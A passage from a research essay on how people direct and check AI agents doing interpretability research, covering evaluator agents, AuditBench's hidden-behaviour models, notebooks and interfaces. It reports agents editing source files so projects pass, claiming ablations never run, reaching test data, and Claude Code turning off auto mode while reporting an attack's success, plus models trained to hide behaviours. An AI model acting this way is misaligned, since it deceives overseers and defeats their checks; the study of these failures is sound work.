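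Tan (2025) gives other examples in *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk about the same work. One agent claimed to have done ablations, but its code contained none. Another "validated" a circuit by checking whether each component was on the list of components it had started with, a test that no circuit could fail.

Three of the researchers evaluated the projects with the same checklist, one person per project. MechEvalAgent found 67 of the 87 problems they identified, and 51 that they hadn't. The 51 are harder to interpret because some disagreements were about the checklist rather than the facts. For instance, MechEvalAgent counted repeated blocks of code as a fault, and the human reviewers often didn't. The reviewers rated its evaluations above 4.7 out of 5 on average, although they were rating their own team's system.

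MechEvalAgent's agreement with the human reviewers was above 80% for the full system and about 45% for versions that could read only the report or could not run the code. Running code made less difference in *FactReview* (2026), which tested an automated reviewer on 28 papers with code. The reviewer wrongly judged claims to be supported 6.5% of the time when it ran the code and 8.0% when it didn't. The two studies measure different things. Many of MechEvalAgent's checks are about whether code works, which is hard to judge without running it, while FactReview can assess many claims from the experimental design and earlier literature.

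The critic also makes mistakes. In early runs, MechEvalAgent sometimes changed the source files so that a project would pass, even though its instructions forbade this. It also altered code it was supposed to copy exactly. Bai and colleagues restricted its file access and used version control to detect changes. Tan acknowledges that nobody knows yet how to evaluate such an evaluator. For now, anyone who receives its report should check the specific cells it mentions, which is still much faster than searching the whole project.

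### When checking takes longer than the experiment

Docent lets a person approve a method before it runs, but the method in an exploratory notebook changes from one cell to the next, so most of the checking happens afterwards. The human reviewers in the study by Bai and colleagues took 2.2 hours per project on average, so a full-time reviewer could check about 18 projects in a 40-hour week. One agent running half-hour experiments could produce 18 results in nine hours, for $9 to $18 in machine time at Seer's prices. The study's reviews were unusually thorough because they included repeating the experiments, but even a reviewer who spent 30 minutes on each result could only keep up with one agent.

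Goodfire argues that a backlog of unchecked experiments does less harm than a backlog of unchecked software. Agents can build an application so complicated that people no longer understand it and must rely on agents for every change, but an unreviewed experiment doesn't stop a researcher from working on a related question. Goodfire calls the backlog of experiments "shallow" validation debt, in contrast to the "deep" debt of software.

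Goodfire recommends asking a model for follow-up experiments after a first success and running them in parallel. If the first success came from a bug, all the follow-ups may be worthless. Even modest error rates add up when results depend on one another. If each of five results has a 90% chance of being sound, and the errors are independent, the chance that all five are sound is only 59%.

A coding error can also make a good idea look useless. The team may then drop it, and later agents will probably not try it again once the failure is in the project's notes. Goodfire also values having several agents work on the same question, because it counts agreement between them as replication. That is reasonable if the agents worked independently, but agents that share a faulty dataset or helper function can all reach the same wrong answer.

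A collection of notebooks may not show which results depend on which. Queen and colleagues criticize single large notebooks for this, and their own system records every step in a tree of saved states. This helped when an audit agent discovered that the research agent had gained access to the test data while developing a model. The team found the round where it happened, restored an earlier state, closed the gap in the sandbox and repeated the affected research. With ordinary notebooks, somebody would have had to work out by hand which later results to discard.

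So Goodfire's distinction holds for side experiments but not for results that other work builds on. A team that can't check everything should check those results first, including failures that made it abandon an idea. An agent could help by starting each notebook with a list of the earlier results the notebook relies on.

### Do agents need their own tools?

Goodfire advises teams not to worry too much about building tools specially for agents. It expects that as agents become more capable, they will need the same things as human colleagues, such as readable code, good documentation and material for newcomers. The notebook supports this view, since it was first a tool for people and agents also work better with it. However, Goodfire had to build a connection before agents could run cells and see the output.

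In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) found that a tool can produce useful evidence and still not help an agent. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as constant flattery or a secret loyalty to Russia's interests, and taught them not to confess. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The researchers then gave the agent additional tools, one at a time. Three of these drew unguarded text from the model, for example by choosing the first words of its reply.

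| What the agent had besides ordinary chat | Runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Steering the model towards honesty | 22.3% |
| One of the three text tools, with the agent writing each input | 34.5–35.0% |
| One of the three text tools, with a second model writing many inputs | 51.6–58.0% |

The researchers give three reasons why good tools failed to help. First, agents often didn't use them. In two-thirds of the runs that offered a text-completion tool, the agent never called it. Second, tools could distract the agent. Models steered towards honesty admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Third, agents had trouble turning evidence into a hypothesis. For example, one model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing in the expected answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features about the input and output formats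 of competitive programming, which was a strong clue, but the agents then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but were valuable in some cases. For one set of models that were sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in eight of 16 runs with the autoencoders, compared with one of 16 without them. The autoencoders' raw output was too long and noisy for the agent, so the researchers had to filter it in several stages first.

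AuditBench therefore confirms a gap between what a tool can reveal and what an agent does with it. No people took part, so it doesn't show that people and agents need different tools. A person might also pursue a false confession or overlook a clue about programming formats. The improvements that helped the agent would probably help a person too, who would also rather read 50 varied replies than write 50 prompts. People and agents may differ most clearly in whether they use the tool at all. Someone who installs a text-completion tool usually has a reason to, but an agent that finds it on a list may need to be told when it is useful.

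The gap may also be smaller with better agents, as Sheshadri and colleagues expect. Haiku 4.5 was a small model, and stronger ones are now available. A direct test of Goodfire's view would give people and agents the same tools and the same models to investigate. Seer's restricted mode would suit the agent runs, since each would have the same functions. Testing people would be harder, because skilled investigators are scarce and can't repeat a case once they know the answer.

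## Directing a long, open-ended investigation

A notebook experiment rarely takes more than an hour, but an investigation can run for weeks and produce more results than anyone can read. The person directing it has to pass on what the team already knows, choose which leads to follow, stop an agent that is going the wrong way, and pick up the work after a break.

### Fixed ends and open directions

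Long projects are easiest to hand over when the agent can measure its own progress. *Long-running Claude for scientific computing* (Mishra-Sharma, 2026) describes giving Claude Opus 4.6 a few days to write a program that predicts properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The goal was to match CLASS, an established program for these predictions, to within 0.1%. The agent could compare its output with CLASS at any time, so Mishra-Sharma only needed to check in occasionally, sometimes by phone. The new program came within 1% of CLASS on its main outputs, but it was not accurate enough everywhere for production use. For a while, the agent tested it at only one setting of the physical parameters, so it could have missed errors at other settings.

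Some alignment research also has a numerical score. Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. They scored each method by the share of the lost performance it recovered, with 1 meaning full recovery. Two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents reached 0.97 after five more days. According to Anthropic, the agents worked for 800 hours in total at a cost of about $18,000, so the two efforts were not equal. Wen, Qiu and colleagues argue that automating well-specified problems like this one could let people spend their time on vaguer, riskier ideas.

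Many interpretability questions are open-ended. *Human-Guided Agentic Research* (2026), a research agenda posted on LessWrong, calls work towards a defined result "destination-focused" and work that explores a promising path without a known end "direction-focused". The researchers who asked why Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered in Russian had no score to measure their progress towards the cause. The best route may lead away from the answer for a while, so a rubric that rewards steady progress could mislead the agent. The person therefore has to judge the agent's route as well as its result, including the paths it abandoned or never tried.

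### One error in a branching investigation

Suppose an agent spends a week investigating why a model refuses harmless requests. (This example is invented.) It runs eight experiments, and each indented one builds on the one it sits under:

- A. Collect 500 refused requests.
  - A1. Find features that are more active on these requests than on others.
    - A1a. Suppress those features.
    - A1b. Look for similar features in another model.
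  - A2. Compare refusal rates across topics.
    - A2a. Reword requests on the topic with the highest rate.
- B. Search the training data for refusals.
  - B1. Sort them by source.

In step A, the agent counted every reply under 15 words as a refusal, so many of the 500 "refusals" are short, correct answers. The features in A1 therefore respond partly to questions that have short answers. Suppressing them in A1a makes the replies longer, which lowers the measured refusal rate and seems to confirm the finding. In A2, geography has the highest refusal rate because a question about a capital city can be answered in one word. Six of the eight results are unreliable, although five of those six experiments contain no mistake of their own.

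According to the agenda, such errors are also harder to trace the deeper they lie. Someone who finds the result of A1b odd will probably check the second model first, and then has to go back through A1 to find the cause.

Which experiment a person checks matters a great deal. If each experiment has a 10% chance of containing its own error, checking and repairing A adds about 0.52 sound results on average, while doing the same for A1a adds about 0.08. Reading ten of the 500 replies would probably have revealed the mistake.

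The agenda gives an example from its author's study of how an agent might get around Claude Code's auto mode, which lets the agent act without asking permission each time. The author had Claude Code attempt an attack. It reported success, and the author asked it to refine the attack. The author didn't find out until a few turns later, from a detail buried in the log, that Claude had simply turned auto mode off.

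### Passing on what the team knows

Goodfire observed that much of what a new agent needs to know is in old chats and people's memories. Writing it down helps only if the agent uses it. In a comment on *Human-Guided Agentic Research*, someone who does interpretability research with agents estimates that they have to send the agents back to the project's documentation about 25% of the time. The agents tend to return to the standard techniques in their training data, even when the project has developed its own.

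The commenter also finds that agents scale up experiments before anyone understands the small version, and quickly turn single findings into general rules. Asking them to report only the data, without interpretation, "helped tremendously". This is an anecdote, and the 25% is one person's impression of unnamed models. But it points to a risk in keeping notes, because later sessions may treat a premature rule as settled once an agent has written it into the project's documentation.

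*A Research Notebook Your Coding Agent Can Use* describes a simple way to keep evidence and conclusions apart. The notebook is a folder of plain text files that the researcher and the agents both read and edit. One file lists open questions, and each experiment has its own file. Findings that draw on several experiments go in a separate folder, and a list links each claim to its evidence. Git, a version-control system, records the date and content of every change. People can read the files in any editor, without a special interface.

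The researcher or agent writes down a prediction before each run and puts the result next to it. For A1a, the entry might predict that suppressing the features will lower refusals from 40% to below 20%, while suppressing random features will change them by less than three points. If both have the same effect, the team will drop the idea. Writing the prediction first makes it harder to invent an explanation afterwards, but it would not have caught the mistake in step A, because the prediction would have come true. A rule that every experiment file must include ten raw examples would have been more likely to catch it.

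The notebook also distinguishes finished jobs from processed ones. A job counts as processed only after a person or an agent has checked its output and updated the record, so whoever starts the next session can see which results are still unchecked.

Mishra-Sharma's agent kept a progress file that included failed approaches and the reasons they failed. Without these notes, later sessions retry the same approaches. One sample entry records that a numerical method could not handle the equations and names its replacement. Recording the reason is as important as recording the failure, because later readers can check whether it still applies.

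The agent could also edit its own standing instructions. This saves the person work but gives mistaken conclusions another way to become rules. In Claude Science, a research workbench from Anthropic, users can review and edit the notes that Claude keeps between sessions, which helps if they read them. All of this advice comes from people who use or sell these methods, and none of them reports testing whether shared notes lead to better research.

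### Choosing the next lead

People still make most decisions about what to do. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analyses about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and estimates that users made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of those about how to carry out the work. A model made these estimates from the transcripts. The typical session had only about four exchanges, and more than half of the sessions were about writing, fixing or testing code, so the figures may not hold for research that lasts weeks.

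In a long project, the agent often ends an experiment by listing suggested next steps. The agenda's author admits to habitually picking one instead of typing a different idea, and proposes moving the "Do something different" box from the bottom of the list to the top.

*Who Does What in AI Auditing?* (Park, Barreto et al., 2026) studied the effect of such suggestions in an experiment with 71 people. The participants tried to make a shopping assistant misbehave, with and without help from a set of agents. One agent suggested attacks, another flagged possible failures in the conversation, and a third drafted the report. With the agents, the average success rate of attacks rose from 4.0% to 14.2%, and individuals tried a wider range of attacks. The suggestions also influenced what people tried next, and sometimes narrowed it.

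People were less active later in the process, often accepting the flagged failures and the draft report with few changes. The agents and the shopping assistant all ran on Gemini 2.5 models, so the agent that looked for failures may have shared some of the assistant's blind spots. The experiment concerned a model's behaviour, not its internal computation, but an interpretability researcher who accepts an agent's lead and then its account of the result faces the same problem.

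A good summary at a decision point could help. The agenda proposes that it show which paths the agent explored, which were dead ends, and which it did not pursue and why. Park and colleagues also interviewed four practitioners who would have to act on audit results. These practitioners wanted to know what the auditors had covered, how each finding came about, and whether they could repeat a successful attack after a repair.

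In the refusal example, the agent would give a summary like this after step A, before starting on A1 and A2. It would explain how it had defined a refusal, show some randomly chosen replies, and list the alternatives it had considered. The Kempner Institute's *Agentic AI in Research*, a guide from Harvard, likewise has the researcher review and steer between stages. The agenda lists how often an agent should stop for this as an open question to study.

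### Interrupting and resuming

Asking a person to approve every action is a poor substitute for good stopping points. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. People who approve almost every request are likely to stop reading them. However, most of these requests were probably harmless, and Anthropic uses the figure to argue for its own product.

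Experienced users seem to supervise differently from new users. The Decoder reports Anthropic data showing that they let more sessions run without approvals but interrupt more often, at about 9% of steps compared with 5%.

*Interaction As Intelligence Part 1* (Ye, Cai and colleagues, 2025) presents Deep Cognition, a system designed to let users interrupt it as it searches the web and writes a report. It shows its reasoning, search terms and current draft as it works. The user can pause it at any moment, add information, change the direction, point it to a particular source or edit the text, and then let it continue. The system is for general research questions, not interpretability.

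In the evaluation, 13 graduate students each spent up to 30 minutes using Deep Cognition on a question of their own. Each student also put that question to three commercial research systems and rated all four systems on five-point scales. Gemini Deep Research was the strongest of the commercial systems.

| Average rating | Deep Cognition | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 5.00 | 4.00 |
| Interruptibility | 4.35 | 3.31 |
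| Ease of collaboration | 4.62 | 3.23 |
| Results worth the effort | 4.52 | 4.08 |
| Coverage of the report | 4.00 | 4.46 |
| Relevance of the report | 3.77 | 4.62 |
| Average of all six report ratings | 4.10 | 4.30 |

The students clearly preferred working with Deep Cognition, but on average they rated Gemini's reports slightly higher. Some of the preference was almost inevitable, since the questions were about features that Deep Cognition's developers had built into it and that its rivals mostly lacked. Deep Cognition's reports averaged only 2.52 when nobody interacted with it, which is better evidence that interruption helps.

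Ye and colleagues also tried the system on 22 difficult web-search questions with known answers. It answered 9 correctly without a person, 10 with users who had a middle-school level of knowledge, and 16 with graduate-level users. This suggests interrupting helps mainly when the person knows something useful. But each group had only four people, and nobody tested what the graduate-level users could find without the system, so some of the improvement may have come from their own knowledge or searching.

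An agent keeps its context when a session is paused, but after a weekend the work may continue in a new session, where the agent has only the written record. Mishra-Sharma starts such sessions by telling Claude to read the progress file and start the next task. The agent also saves a version of its work after every meaningful step, so a person who finds an error can return to an earlier state.

Agents also sometimes stop too early. Mishra-Sharma describes a loop that prompts the agent to check whether it has really finished each time it claims to be done, up to 20 times in the example given. This works well when the goal is 0.1% accuracy. In an open-ended investigation, the same loop could just produce more branches for somebody to check.

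### People, agents and both together

No published controlled study appears to compare a person alone, an agent alone, and the two together on an interpretability task. The closest studies each omit part of this comparison or examine something else.

| Study | Task | Person alone | Agent alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haklay and colleagues | Explaining circuit components | Earlier published work | Yes | No |
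| Sheshadri and colleagues | Finding hidden behaviours | No | Yes | No |
| Wen and colleagues | Training with weak supervision | Yes | Yes | No |
| Park and colleagues | Attacking a shopping assistant | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ye and colleagues | Answering web-search questions | No | Yes | Yes |

To show what a shared workspace adds, a study has to test people alone, the agent alone, and the two together. Suppose that people alone find 40% of the hidden behaviours in a set of models, the agent alone finds 65%, and people working with the agent find 60%. Without the agent-alone result, the workspace would look like a success, even though adding people made the result slightly worse.

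The models with hidden behaviours would suit such a study, but their answers are already known, so the investigation has a fixed end. An open-ended investigation would be much harder to score, because its most valuable result might be a question nobody had thought to ask.

### Are purpose-built interfaces worth making?

Another commenter on the agenda considers this kind of work risky because tools built around the weaknesses of current models soon go out of date. The comment links to a founder's account of closing a start-up that had tried to automate safety research. Claude Code had replaced an early version of the start-up's agent software and later gained much the same features as the start-up's tool for managing parallel sessions. Mishra-Sharma also finds that more capable models need less custom-built support.

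An agent can also produce a display on request, such as a timeline or a map of the experiments so far, so nobody has to design it in advance. The commenter sees no need for special interfaces if agents acquire good research judgement and report faithfully. An agent that departs from its original goal may have found something more important, so a tool that flags every departure as a fault could hinder the investigation.

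The agenda responds that an agent shouldn't control how people see its own work, because the display could hide something important, deliberately or by accident. In the refusal example, the agent could draw a clear chart of refusals by topic that matches the data exactly but is still wrong, because it uses the same definition of a refusal. A consistent layout is also easier to reason about, because people know where to look and don't have to learn a new one each time.

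The author presents the agenda as research into what makes a good interface, with findings that agents could use when they generate one. The author concedes that the case is weaker if agents become as capable and aligned as people, but doubts that anyone can currently tell when that has happened. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (Kong, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lends the author some support, concluding that more automation can hide failures instead of removing them.

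The worry about short-lived tools is a good reason not to build elaborate software for managing agents. It applies much less to a permanent record that the agent can add to but not rewrite, containing every run, the raw data and the history of changes, because a better model doesn't make such a record obsolete. An agent can generate whatever display the person wants from the record, and the person or a second agent can check the display against it. Neither side of the dispute offers measurements. It would help to know whether people catch more planted errors with a fixed display than with one made by the agent under review.

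### Asking the subject model to explain itself

In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) propose a different arrangement, in which the subject model is also the agent and helps people understand it through conversation. They call this agentic interpretability and give it three core properties. The model offers help without waiting for the right question, the explanation develops over several turns, and the model keeps track of what the person knows and misunderstands. The person, in turn, should get better at understanding the model.

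Their examples are hypothetical. In "open-model surgery", researchers talk to a model while switching off its connections or amplifying its activations, and ask it to explain what changed. Their analogy is brain surgery on a patient who is awake. Another example is close to a shared project memory. A model trained on a project's whole history, including code changes, failed experiments and discussions, could suggest hypotheses or point out patterns the team had missed.

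Kim and colleagues are open about what their approach gives up:

- A conversation may miss important behaviour, especially if the model is deceptive. For high-stakes uses, such as auditing a model for hidden goals, they consider methods that inspect its internals a better fit.
- Two people can examine the same attribution graph, but each has a different conversation. A written summary at the end would give them something to share, though they acknowledge that producing a good one is not trivial.
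- The person's replies are part of the method, which makes experiments hard to control and repeat. Another model can play the person's part only to some extent.

Kim and colleagues also accept that models often don't know why they behave as they do. For example, when Huang and colleagues asked Llama whether it had used a shortcut, it tended to make up a mathematical trick. In open-model surgery, researchers would change the model themselves and compare its explanation with the change they made. Kim and colleagues argue that a deceptive model would have difficulty keeping its explanations consistent under these conditions, but they report no experiment that tests this.

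One suggested measure of success is how well the person can predict the model's behaviour on new inputs. After a conversation about refusals, for instance, the person would guess which of 100 new requests the model will refuse. If it refuses 30 of them, getting 72 right would show almost no understanding, because always guessing "no refusal" gets 70 right. The test doesn't depend on how the person learned about the model, so it could also compare an hour of conversation with an hour spent examining features or reading transcripts.
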